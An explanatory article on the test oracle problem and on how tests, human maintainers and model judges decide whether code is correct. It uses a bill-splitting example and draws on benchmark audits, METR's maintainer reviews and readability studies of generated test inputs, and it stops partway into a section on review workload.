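# Human and model review of code when tests cannot decide whether it is correct

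## Why passing tests can leave correctness undecided

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking what it does. Many projects also use code review, in which a programmer reads new code before it becomes part of the product. Language models can now do some of this reading. Developers rely on tests wherever they can because a computer can easily repeat them thousands of times. But a program can pass every test and still be wrong, or be right in ways its tests can't show, and someone then has to judge the code by other means.

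### What a test compares

Patel and Hierons (2018) describe the usual testing routine in *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems*. The tester chooses an input, works out the expected output, runs the program, and compares the actual output with the expected one. If the two differ, the tester concludes that the program has a fault.

Take a function that splits a restaurant bill "evenly" among n people. It works in whole cents, because nobody can pay a third of a cent. A programmer might write it in the Python language like this:

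```python
def split_evenly(total, n):
    return [total // n] * n
```

The double slash divides and discards the remainder, and the rest of the line gives the result to each of the n people. The programmer tests the function with a bill of 900 cents and 3 people, expecting three shares of 300, and it passes. It would pass whether or not the code handled remainders, because 900 divided by 3 leaves none. With a bill of 1000 cents, the same function returns three shares of 333, which add up to 999, one cent less than the bill.

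The programmer decided that 300 each was the correct result. Whatever decides whether a program's behaviour on a given input is correct is called a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to work by William Howden in 1978. It formally defines an oracle as a partial function from a sequence of inputs and observed responses to true or false. "Partial" means that the oracle gives no verdict for some inputs. The 900-cent test is an extreme case because it gives a verdict for only one bill. The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for any given input.

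Elaine Weyuker, who wrote an early paper on the subject, pointed out that some programs are inherently hard to check because people write them to find answers they don't already have. Even then, a tester can often reject a result without knowing the right one. DevelopSense, a blog on software testing, gives the example of a cosine, which always lies between −1 and 1, so an output of 4.2 must be wrong.

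### Four kinds of oracle

Barr and colleagues sort oracles by where the judgment comes from. A specified oracle comes from a statement of what the program must do, precise enough for a computer to check. For the bill splitter, one such statement is that the shares add up to the total. A computer can check this for any bill, and the function above fails the check at 1000 cents. The survey gives a similar example for a stack, a data structure in which the last item added is the first removed. Adding an item to a stack that is not full and then removing it must leave the stack unchanged. But few programs have a full set of such statements, and existing statements soon fall out of date.

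Without a specification, testers can derive an oracle from sources such as the documentation, an earlier version of the program, or a second version that another team wrote independently. They can also use a known relation between several runs, which researchers call a metamorphic relation. For example, e^a multiplied by e^−a equals 1, so a tester can check an exponential function's outputs for 0.3 and −0.3 against each other without knowing either correct value. For the bill splitter, under any fixed rule for leftover cents, adding one cent per person to the bill should raise every share by exactly one cent. The cent-losing function satisfies this relation (raising the bill from 1000 to 1003 cents raises three shares from 333 to 334), so the check misses the bug. Comparing a program with an earlier version similarly misses any fault that both versions share.

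An implicit oracle needs no knowledge of the particular program. Crashes are nearly always faults, and so are buffer overflows, in which a program writes data past the end of the memory reserved for it. The bill splitter crashes when n is 0 because it divides by zero. But Barr and colleagues point out that behaviour that is abnormal in one system may be normal in another. For the bill splitter, stopping with an error may be the desired behaviour when there is nobody to split the bill between.

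When none of these works, a person has to judge whether the output is correct. That person is called a human oracle, and the time and effort spent judging is the human oracle cost. Someone who sees shares of 334, 333 and 333 can say that they look fine, relying on unwritten customs about money and friendship. Researchers have studied this situation the least. Of the 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 that Barr and colleagues classified, 56 dealt with the lack of any automatic oracle, compared with 317 on specified oracles and 245 on derived ones.

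### Weak tests, wrong tests and open requirements

If the bill splitter's only test is the 900-cent one, its tests are too weak. The right behaviour is clear, since any caller would want the shares to add up, and one test with 1000 cents would check for it. Benchmarks can have the same problem. SWE-Bench Pro scores language models on programming tasks from real projects by running tests that the model does not see. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of its 731 public tasks, human reviewers picked low test coverage as the leading problem for 9.4% of the benchmark. An incomplete solution could pass those tasks.

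Tests can also be wrong. Suppose the programmer had run the faulty function on 1000 cents and copied its output, 333, 333, 333, into a test as the expected answer. The faulty code would then pass and the repaired code would fail. Other wrong tests depend on details unrelated to the task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from an earlier benchmark of the same type. The task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type annotations. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a solution that does the same work under another name fails before the tests check its behaviour. In another task, the description covers one fault in a mathematical function while the tests cover three.

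OpenAI engineers audited 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently over 64 runs, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description did not mention. Because the audit covered only problems the model had trouble solving, these percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark.

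Now suppose the programmer repairs the bill splitter so that no cent goes missing. The shares must be whole cents, they must add up, and "evenly" presumably means that no two of them differ by more than one cent. In general, write the total as qn + r, where q is the result of the division and r the remainder. Then r people pay q + 1 cents and the other n − r pay q. The number of ways to choose who pays more is

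n! / (r! (n − r)!)

Splitting 1000 cents among 3 people leaves 1 extra cent, which any of them could pay, so there are 3 possible answers. With 6 people, each pays 166 cents and 4 of them pay one cent more, which gives 15 possible answers. All of these answers meet the requirement as stated. No test can determine which one is correct until someone decides who should pay the extra cents.

Real products differ in who gets the leftover cent. In the documentation of Money, a PHP library, it depends on the order of the list. When a profit of 5 cents is split 70 to 30, the 70% owner gets 4 cents if listed first and 3 cents if listed second. Tricount, an app for shared expenses, tells users that when three people split $100, one of them will have a share of $33.34. In Splitwise's *[BUG] splitting expense by shares calculation isn't accurate*, a user of that competing app complained that the amounts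 changed whenever he deleted a digit and retyped it. The company replied that its app assigned the extra pennies at random, which in theory would be fair over time, and that the amounts would vary much less in the next Android version.

The money library from Shopify, the e-commerce company, lets the caller choose how to distribute leftover cents. A pull request on GitHub, *Create new :nearest strategy for Money::Allocator*, added a third rule to the existing two. Splitting $10.55 into 25%, 50% and 25% gives exact shares of $2.6375, $5.275 and $2.6375. Rounding each share down to the cent leaves two cents, which the three rules distribute as follows.

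| Rule for leftover cents | 25% share | 50% share | 25% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the first share onwards | 2.64 | 5.28 | 2.63 |
| From the last share backwards | 2.63 | 5.28 | 2.64 |
| To the shares nearest the next whole cent | 2.64 | 5.27 | 2.64 |

The third rule came about because merchants occasionally complained of a two-cent overcharge on every transaction. There was no overcharge, and a test that added up the shares would have passed because the amounts balanced. The merchants objected to how the cents were allocated. The new rule still doesn't settle the restaurant bill, since three exact shares of 333.33 cents are all equally near the next cent and something else has to break the tie.

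Whether a test is right can therefore depend on what people have decided. A test that expects 334, 333, 333, in that order, is wrong if the requirement is only to split the amount evenly, because it rejects 333, 333, 334, which is just as even. If the product owner then decides that the first person on the list pays the extra cent, the same test becomes right. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro has a category for tasks whose descriptions omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that a programmer could not reasonably infer. Writing more tests solves the problem of weak tests, but when a requirement is undecided, it only enforces whichever answer the test writer preferred.

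### What tests observe poorly

Even good tests of a settled requirement leave much of a program's behaviour unchecked. Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* discusses an argument by Doug Hoffman. A program that adds 2 and 2 and takes ten hours to return 4 will pass a test that compares only the sum. The tester can add a time limit, but the test still does not check the contents of memory, the files on the disk, or any email the program sent without authorization. Nobody can list every such thing in advance. The tester cannot inspect the whole machine afterwards either, because each diagnostic command changes the state that the next one examines.

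Some security faults are in behavior that the tests don't check. A bill splitter that returns correct shares but also writes each diner's name and debt to a publicly readable file will pass every test of the shares. Other security faults are easier to find automatically. Fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of random inputs and checks for failures, commonly finds buffer overflows and memory leaks.

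Tests miss poor readability for a different reason. They run the program, and tangled code can run as well as clear code. If the programmer gave every variable in the bill splitter a meaningless name, all the tests would give the same results, but the next person to work on it would need longer to understand it. Tests can also miss code that is inconsistent with the rest of the codebase. Shopify's engineering blog advises teams to agree on a rounding method and use it throughout. If a product's invoices charge the leftover cent to the first person and a new bill splitter charges it to the last, the splitter could pass all its own tests even though the two screens would show amounts that differ by a cent.

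### Review and its errors

Code review can cover these matters. A reviewer reads a change (a proposed edit to the codebase, usually submitted as a pull request), comments on it, and decides whether it may be merged into the project. A maintainer is someone with the authority to accept changes. In the GitHub discussion of the Shopify change, one reviewer noticed that the library's documentation did not explain the rounding rules. Another doubted that the backwards rule was worth maintaining, since callers could reverse their own lists; the author agreed, but kept it because existing code relied on it. Reviewers also asked whether the new arithmetic had altered any old behaviour, and suggested writing tests for the old behaviour first. The author ran the applicable new tests against the old code and reported that they all passed. The review therefore led to better use of tests, as well as judgments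 about upkeep that tests would not have provided.

A language model can also grade code or choose between versions of it, and one used this way is called a model judge. If it works from the text of the code alone, without running anything, its verdict is execution-free.

Tests, people and model judges can all go wrong in two ways. A false acceptance approves a change that deserved rejection, and a false rejection turns away a change that deserved approval. Kaner calls the corresponding mistakes in testing the miss and the false alarm. Barr and colleagues define the matter against an imaginary oracle G, the "ground truth", which always gives the right answer. For an oracle D and an observed behaviour a:

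- D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), so that everything it accepts is correct and it makes no false acceptances.
- D is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), so that it accepts everything correct and makes no false rejections.

A reviewer can be sound by rejecting every change, or complete by approving every change, but in general no reviewer can be both. By these definitions the 900-cent test is not wrong, since 300 cents each is the right answer for that bill. The false acceptance happens when someone treats the pass as approval of the whole function.

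Nobody can know the ground truth except in trivial cases, so researchers who measure how often a check errs have to treat another verdict, called the reference label, as true. Barr and colleagues also allow for a philosophical view on which correctness is a subjective human assessment, so a human oracle can be both sound and complete. That view fits the question of who pays the extra cent, where the right person's decision makes the answer correct, but it does not fit the missing cent, because 999 is not equal to 1000 even if a reviewer approves the code.

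Review is fallible too, so it matters which errors a check makes and how often. One study that Barr and colleagues cite used Daikon, a tool that watches a program run and infers rules that seem to hold, such as "this value is never negative". When people sorted these rules into correct and incorrect, they misclassified half of the incorrect ones. The task is unusual, so the figure may not apply to ordinary code review. But the SWE-Bench Pro audit also found disagreement, even though its reviewers were experienced engineers trained for the job. Five of them reviewed each of 286 suspect tasks. The engineers marked 249 tasks as broken, while OpenAI's analysis pipeline, which relied on AI agents, marked 200. In 74% of cases, the engineers' judgments overlapped with the fault categories that the pipeline had assigned.

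## Finding out what the tests have not settled

A reviewer who must accept or reject a change can save effort by first listing which points the passing tests establish and which they leave open. To do this, the reviewer traces each requirement to a test that checks it, looks for tests that require details nobody asked for, and checks what the change altered outside the tested code. The reviewer then considers whether one more test could settle each open point, and uses judgment only for the points that remain.

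### Tracing each requirement to a test

*Research Update* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, includes a task small enough to trace in full. The task was to write a function for stdlib, a large JavaScript library, that extracts part of a text by counting grapheme clusters, the units that a reader sees as single characters. A family emoji is one cluster, although a computer stores it as several codes joined together. The function had to handle these clusters properly and require all three arguments: the text, the start and the end.

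The human-written tests fall into ten groups. Matching them to the request gives a list like this one.

| Point | What the tests establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Handling of clusters | The function cuts samples of English, Hindi, Chinese and emoji in the right places | Texts unlike the samples |
| Three compulsory arguments | The function declares three arguments | What happens when a caller omits one |
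| Negative positions | They count back from the end of the text | Whether anyone asked for this, since the request doesn't mention it |
| Readability | Nothing | Everything |

One test, titled "the function has an arity of 3", counts the arguments in the function's declaration. It does not check what happens when a caller leaves one out, which JavaScript allows. METR shows the human-written function next to one written by an AI agent (a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own). If a caller omits the end position, the human version returns empty text and the agent's version stops with an error. The arity test cannot distinguish these behaviours, so someone has to decide which one was requested.

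Running a new test on the old code is a quick way to find out whether it checks the change at all. OpenAI explains that each problem in SWE-bench Verified, one of the two benchmarks it audited, has some tests that fail on the original code and pass after a correct fix, and others that pass both times and so guard existing behaviour. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, that also requires tests written by agents to fail on the original code. But a test that calls a function missing from the old code will fail there whatever else it checks, so the reviewer should also look at why it failed.

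*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines fixes that coding agents made to slow code. In 17 of 28 merged fixes, the agents' tests also passed on the unfixed code, so they are no evidence that the code got faster. They can still help check that the fix did not change the code's results. When the researchers measured 30 merged fixes themselves, 18 delivered the improvement by their criterion, while 9 brought no significant gain or made performance worse.

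*All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) covers a much larger sample, 86,156 changes that agents made to test files, and finds weak or no explicit checks of the result in 80.2% of them. A program classified the changes, and its labels matched human labels on 86.7% of a sample of 384. The 80.2% probably overstates the problem, because an edit that leaves an existing test file's checks unchanged may contain no checks itself. Among newly created test files, the share with strong checks ranged from 18% to 67% depending on the agent. A merge also doesn't show that someone examined the strength of the tests. Pull requests with the strongest tests were merged less often than those with weak tests (59.7% against 72.6%), though they were also larger and went to more popular projects.

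### Tests that require unstated details

The stdlib tests require negative positions to count back from the end, but this rule is not in the request. A programmer could still guess it, because JavaScript's own slicing function works that way. METR considered the instructions clear and unambiguous.

When code fails a test like this, the reviewer should look in the request, and then in the surrounding code, for anything that would have shown the programmer what the test expects. If neither contains it, the test may be rejecting correct work. A project's conventions often resolve what looks like an ambiguity in the request, so OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro gave AI agents access to each project to run the tests and study nearby code. The reviewer can also write a second valid solution that differs from the expected one and see whether it passes. Lu and colleagues required their task writers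 to do this, and treated a failure as a sign that the grading was too rigid.

The two OpenAI audits are the main evidence on how common such false rejections are, but their percentages depend on how OpenAI chose the problems. The 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified is a share of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had trouble solving. Choosing hard problems favors those with faulty tests, because a test that rejects correct code makes a problem hard to solve. The 59.4% comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The share for the full benchmark could be higher, because the audit skipped the other 362 problems. The audit would also tend to miss tests that are too weak, because models pass them easily and those problems are then not selected for audit.

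Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had estimated that only 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified was flawed, partly because maintainers had merged the original fix for every problem. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 16% unless the two organisations defined flaws differently. In OpenAI's audit, at least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported. But three experts had also reviewed each problem independently when OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024, and they missed the flawed ones. Over-strict tests are evidently easy to miss, even for people who are looking for them. The Decoder, a news site, said OpenAI might have a strategic motive for retiring the benchmark, since rivals' models can look better than they are if they saw the answers in training.

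Models can also pass an over-strict test by reproducing a memorized solution. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not call for. The model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the name from the software's release notes. A pass therefore doesn't prove that the description contained enough information to solve the problem.

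For SWE-Bench Pro, an automated filter picked out the 286 suspect tasks after reading the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks. The agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks broken, which is 27.4% of the 731, and the engineers judged 249 broken, which is 34.1%. Both percentages are calculated as if every unflagged task were sound.

They also mix two opposite errors. The engineers' 34.1% includes the 9.4% of tasks whose main fault was low test coverage, which can let incorrect code pass. The rest of that 34.1%, about a quarter of the benchmark, has other faults, such as over-strict tests and missing requirements, which mostly cause correct code to fail. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after this audit. It attributed much of the trouble to the tests' origin in open-source projects,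 where programmers write tests to validate one particular change, often after a long discussion, and don't intend them to grade every possible solution.

### What changed outside the tested code

The reviewer should also compare the list of changed files with what the request required. Agents sometimes leave debugging files behind. METR's researchers removed such files by hand before showing agents' changes to maintainers in the study described below. An unnecessary edit to shared code is much more serious than a stray file, because other parts of the project may depend on the old behaviour. If no test covers those parts, the edit can break them without causing a test to fail.

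FrontierCode automates part of this check. For each task, it can list the files a change may touch and limit the number of changed lines, and it can use a language model to check that an edit stays inside a given function. These limits work because a maintainer who knew the right fix helped to set them. A reviewer of new work has no such limits and must ask why the change needed to touch each unexpected file.

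### Whether one more test could settle the matter

Another test can settle some of the open points. *SWE-Gate* (2026) starts from review comments that set a condition for accepting a change, such as keeping the code compatible with existing uses. The researchers turned these conditions into tests and ran them separately from the tests of basic function. Many repairs by AI agents passed the functional tests but failed the new ones. So tests can check some objections that might look like a maintainer's taste, although in these cases a person had to think of the requirement before anyone could write the test. A computer can also check speed. *Merged, Not Measured* suggests giving maintainers a measurement they can repeat, which would be more informative than a claim that the code is faster.

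Testing the omitted argument in the stdlib function would take only a few lines, but someone must first decide what should happen. The agent's version also contains a branch that no test input can reach. The code counts the breaks between clusters, adds one, and then has a special branch for a total of zero, which can never occur. The branch doesn't affect the results, but the next programmer may waste time working out what it is for.

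Lu and colleagues describe a case in which two versions of the code behave identically, but the maintainer accepts only one. The task was to route every warning in a program through a new function, `LOG_WARNING`. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, repeatedly sent the first line through the new function and wrote the rest directly to the error output, as the old code had done. Both versions now print the same text in the same place, but if someone later changes the function to write warnings elsewhere, the model's version will split each long warning between two places. A simple text search could find the direct writes, but deciding that they should block the change required the maintainer's knowledge of the project.

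Writing down all such knowledge takes a long time. The maintainers who created FrontierCode's tasks spent more than 40 hours on each one, including several rounds of revision. A benchmark can reuse that work with every new model, but a project reviews most changes only once. For an ordinary change, it makes sense to add the tests that are quick to write and leave the remaining points to a reviewer.

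### How often maintainers turn down changes that pass

METR (2026) measured how much can remain undecided about code after it passes its tests. Its researchers recruited four active maintainers of open-source Python projects (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) to review 296 AI-written changes for 95 of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Five models wrote the changes, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet of mid-2024 to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 of 2025. Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests, and the researchers used the other 31 for a separate check on the tests.

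The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had once merged, mixed in with the AI-written ones. They worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each change or requested further work. METR did not tell them who had written each change, but they may sometimes have guessed, because AI-written code can have a recognisable style and a maintainer may remember an old change.

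The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, even though their own projects had merged every one of them. METR treats this figure as a measure of the noise in maintainers' decisions and divides the models' scores by it. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, for instance, the adjusted score is

34% / 68% = 50%

These numbers illustrate the method and are not results from any model. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human-written changes pass the tests.

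Averaged over the five models, the test score was 24.2 percentage points higher than the adjusted maintainer score. Without the adjustment the gap was 34.9 points. The scores themselves follow from these two gaps. Let T be the average percentage of changes that passed the tests and M the percentage that maintainers accepted, counting every change that failed the tests as rejected. Then

T − M = 34.9

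T − M / 0.68 = 24.2

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives M ≈ 22.7, and so T ≈ 57.6. About 58% of the changes passed the tests, and maintainers accepted about 23% of all the changes, or 33% after the adjustment. So maintainers rejected about 6 in 10 of the changes that passed, or about 4 in 10 after the adjustment. METR describes this share as "roughly half".

The adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good work equally often regardless of who wrote it, which may not be true. Some of the old human-written changes may fall short of the projects' current standards, in which case maintainers were right to reject them. If maintainers recognised others and approved them for that reason, the 68% is too high. The maintainers did think most of the human-written changes were nearly ready to merge, rating them about 90% of the way there on average. METR got very similar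 results with a more lenient measure, which counted a change as a pass if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way there.

Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some rejections were for poor code quality, including verbose code and departures from the project's standards. Others were because the change broke other code or did not solve the original problem, even though it had passed the tests. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more failures of core functionality among its passing changes. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests drew complaints only about quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

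The 31 changes that had failed the tests covered 27 problems, and METR found that the tests had rejected valid work in only one of the 27 problems. That rate is far lower than OpenAI's 59.4%, but OpenAI asked whether a test could reject a correct solution, while METR asked whether it had rejected one that a maintainer would merge. METR's sample was also small and not random. Even in a random sample, 1 case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

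After adjustment, the main gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one maintainer reviewing, so the study can't show whether their larger gaps reflect the project's standards or that maintainer's own.

METR lists further limits. The maintainers knew that the changes had passed a set of tests, but they did not have continuous integration, which automatically runs a project's tests and style checks on each proposed change. They reviewed old problems from one benchmark, and all the agents ran on the same software. The models could not revise their work, whereas a human contributor would normally revise it after receiving comments. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it expects that better instructions would fix many of the faults. The maintainers ignored whether a change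 came with adequate tests of its own, which favoured the models.

### The smaller study of 2025

That last condition matters for the comparison with METR's earlier study, which included the stdlib function. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks, 15 from stdlib and 3 from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent could not see the tests, and METR excluded runs in which it had found the human solution online. The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its attempts, plus or minus 19 points.

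METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the changes and judged none ready to merge, though four had passed the tests. The table gives the share of changes with each fault.

| Fault | Failed the tests (11 changes) | Passed the tests (4 changes) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Inadequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing faults | 73% | 75% |
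| Other quality faults | 64% | 50% |

The last column covers only four changes, so each one accounts for 25%. The table still suggests that passing the tests had little to do with whether the documentation or formatting was acceptable. METR estimated that the four changes would each need an average of 26 minutes of human work before a project could merge them, about a third of the time the tasks had originally taken, but called its estimates very rough.

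Ignoring the agent's own tests, as the 2026 study did, would not have made these changes acceptable. Each of the 15 had at least three of the five faults, so each would still have had at least two. The tasks in the 2025 study were also much larger, with human solutions averaging more than 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study. Both projects are large and mature, with higher standards for documentation and testing than many others. The 2026 study is better evidence because it used real maintainers, hid who wrote the code, and covered 95 problems and five models. The 2025 study is small, but it suggests that the gap may be wider for larger tasks.

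### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated METR's blinded review with models released in 2026. The nearest substitute is FrontierCode, which Cognition published in June 2026. It has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects, and the projects' maintainers wrote the criteria for an acceptable change. Some criteria are blockers, which a solution must meet before a maintainer would merge it. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, it gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets.

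The best model at publication, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. The share of its solutions that cleared every blocker must be at least as high as these scores, because a solution can clear them all and still lose points on the other criteria.

These results suggest that newer models still often fall short of what maintainers want, but they can't be compared with METR's. Cognition deliberately made the tasks hard, and a language model grades some of the criteria in place of the maintainer. Cognition also sells coding agents, and its claim that FrontierCode makes far fewer grading errors than SWE-Bench Pro rests on its own analysis. Lu and colleagues give no score for human-written changes to compare with METR's 68%, so a low score could mean that the models' code is poor or that the criteria are stricter than the maintainers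 would be in practice.

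## Getting a verdict from a person, and what it costs

The cost of leaving the remaining points to a person depends on how many verdicts the change needs and how hard each one is to give. If it needs n verdicts and each takes t minutes on average, the human oracle cost is

C = n × t

*Search-Based Generation of Human Readable Test Data* (Afshan, 2013) divides the cost in the same way for computer-generated tests. Generators tend to produce many test cases, several of which may check the same thing, and the inputs often look like random characters. Afshan calls the cost of reading such inputs the qualitative human oracle cost.

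Reducing the number of verdicts (n) can increase the time each one takes (t). A test of an expense-sharing app might record twelve payments from a group holiday, delete two of them and then work out who owes whom. It needs only one verdict, but the reviewer has to follow fourteen steps to give it. A test with two payments and one deletion would be quicker to judge and may run the same code.

### Fewer verdicts

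Suppose a generator produces 20 bills for the bill splitter. Several divide exactly, such as 900 cents among 3 people and 1200 cents among 4, so someone who has judged one learns little from the others. Testers call removing such near-duplicates test suite reduction, and here it might leave these five.

| Bill in cents | People | Reason to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 3 | No cents left over |
| 1000 | 3 | One cent left over |
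| 1001 | 3 | Two cents left over |
| 2 | 3 | Fewer cents than people |
| 1000 | 1 | One person pays everything |

The grouping is a guess about the code, and it can hide faults. If the function went wrong only with more than 100 people, none of the five bills would reveal it.

A computer can then do part of the judging by checking that the shares add up to the total and that no two differ by more than a cent. When the bill divides exactly, only one answer passes both checks, so 900 cents among 3 people and 1000 cents for 1 person no longer need a human verdict. The other three bills all depend on who pays the extra cents, so the person answers that one question instead of judging 20 bills.

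### Inputs that a person can recognise

In *An Investigation into Qualitative Human Oracle Costs*, Afshan and McMinn (2011) considered why generated inputs are hard to judge. A generator has no information about the program's subject, so its values for countries, names or dates are arbitrary, and testers need extra time to understand them. The paper proposed experiments to measure this effect, and Afshan's thesis reports two such experiments.

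One experiment used 14 short Java methods (named pieces of code, like the bill-splitting function) from open-source projects. Students and paid internet users supplied example inputs. A search program started from these examples and varied them to run as many branches of the code as it could. For comparison, the program also started from random inputs.

Participants who reported some programming experience read a description of one method and saw eight inputs, four from each search, in random order. They typed the output they expected for each input while a web page timed them. Afshan treated the first two answers as practice and excluded anyone who got fewer than half of the eight right. That left about 250 answers from the paid participants per method for each kind of input. Students judged only five of the methods, and their few answers showed no significant differences.

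For 9 of the 14 methods, paid participants reached correct answers significantly faster with the inputs based on human examples. The average time fell most for a method that finds the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, from 60.9 seconds to 17.7. Accuracy rose significantly for two methods. When participants counted the days between two dates, 92.3% of their answers were correct with the human-based inputs and 17.9% with the arbitrary ones.

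Bill splitting needs similar arithmetic. A generator might produce a bill of 48,271,993 cents and 617 people. To judge the result, someone has to work out that 381 people pay 78,237 cents and 236 pay 78,236, then check a list of 617 numbers. A bill of 1000 cents and 3 people also leaves a remainder, and most people can see at once that 334, 333 and 333 is as even as possible. If the times were the same as for common divisors, judging 20 arbitrary bills would take about 20 minutes, and judging 5 recognisable ones about a minute and a half.

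For four methods, however, the human-based inputs took longer to judge. The table compares these four with the common-divisor method and gives the share of planted faults that the full set of inputs from each search detected.

| Task of the method | Time, human-based | Time, arbitrary | Faults found, human-based | Faults found, arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a common divisor | 17.7 s | 60.9 s | 84% | 83% |
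| Check a chemical's CAS number | 52.9 s | 6.2 s | 89% | 3% |
| Find the prefix of a web address | 25.3 s | 17.7 s | 82% | 27% |
| Check an email address | 8.9 s | 6.4 s | 80% | 56% |
| Calculate a factorial | 10.7 s | 8.7 s | 82% | 68% |

The arbitrary inputs for the CAS method were strings such as `q5'fy#ap%FAUm`, which anyone can reject at a glance. The human-based inputs included valid numbers such as 7732-18-5, which identifies water. To confirm that number, a person takes the digits before the last one, multiplies them by 1, 2, 3 and so on from right to left, and adds the products:

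8×1 + 1×2 + 2×3 + 3×4 + 7×5 + 7×6 = 105

The total ends in 5, which matches the last digit. This check takes much longer than rejecting gibberish, but the arbitrary inputs were quick to judge because they tested almost nothing. None of them was valid, and they detected only 3% of the planted faults.

Collecting examples from people has a cost of its own, so Afshan's other experiment generated readable text without them. Afshan, McMinn and Stevenson (2013) also presented this technique in *Evolving Readable String Test Inputs Using a Natural Language Model*. The language model is far simpler than today's. It estimates how likely each character is to follow the one before it, based on the text of *Moby-Dick*. For a string of k characters with estimated probabilities p₁ to pₖ,

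score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)^(1/k)

Taking the kth root keeps long strings from scoring lower just because they are long. The word "software" scores about 0.14 and the string "0NytRV8*" about 0.0005. The search first finds a string that reaches the required branch of the code, then keeps altering it to raise the score while still reaching that branch.

One of the methods converts text to lower case, removes the underscores and capitalises the letter after each one. The ordinary search produced the input `#qp}^bkJ';_ir9` for this method, while the search with the language model produced `inererof_yo`, which is not English but is easier to read. The thesis gives the correct output for the first string with a capital J, but the method's code would make that letter lower case, so even an expert can evidently make a mistake with such a string.

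Participants judged the more readable inputs significantly faster for 10 of 17 methods. Accuracy rose significantly for three methods and fell significantly for none, and the more readable inputs detected about as many planted faults as the less readable ones. For the underscore method, the average time for a correct answer halved from 32.9 to 16.4 seconds, and the share of correct answers rose from 59.2% to 90.4%. Readability made no difference for a method that capitalises the first letter of a text, because a person can ignore the rest.

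*An LLM-based Readability Measurement for Unit Tests' Context-aware Inputs* (2024) criticises the technique because its score does not depend on the code under test. A parameter named `email` needs an email address and one named `city` needs a city name, but a string can resemble English without being either.

Afshan's experiments also used short methods that a few lines of text could explain. An answer counted as correct if it matched what the method returned, so participants were predicting the output of code that Afshan assumed was correct. The results show how using readable inputs affects the effort needed to work out an answer, but not whether people would catch a faulty program more often.

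### Narrow questions and recorded answers

It is hard to say whether the bill splitter is right because the question covers all of its behavior, including the arithmetic, the leftover cents and the case of zero diners. Once a computer has checked the arithmetic, the reviewer can ask the product owner a narrower question that can be answered without reading any code: "When three people split 1000 cents, should the first person on the list pay the extra cent, or the last, or someone chosen at random?"

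Listing the alternatives helps, because someone who sees only 334, 333, 333 and the question "OK?" may approve the split without noticing that the first person always pays more. Afshan's participants wrote down the output they expected without seeing the program's output, which takes more effort but means the program's answer cannot influence theirs. A product owner who answers the narrow question has not approved anything else about the change.

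If the product owner chooses the first person, the reviewer can record the decision as a test:

```python
def test_first_people_listed_pay_leftover_cents():
    for total, n in [(1000, 3), (1001, 3), (2, 3)]:
        q, r = divmod(total, n)
        assert split_evenly(total, n) == [q + 1] * r + [q] * (n - r)
```

The function `divmod` returns the quotient and the remainder. The test applies the rule to all three bills with leftover cents, although the product owner considered only one of them. If a later change reverses the order, the test fails and nobody has to ask the question again. A comment recording who made the decision also lets the next programmer tell a deliberate rule from an accident of the old code. Recording a mistaken verdict preserves the mistake, as with the test that expected 333, 333, 333.

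### When changes arrive faster than people can review them

These methods reduce the effort of judging one change, but the total effort also depends on the number of changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

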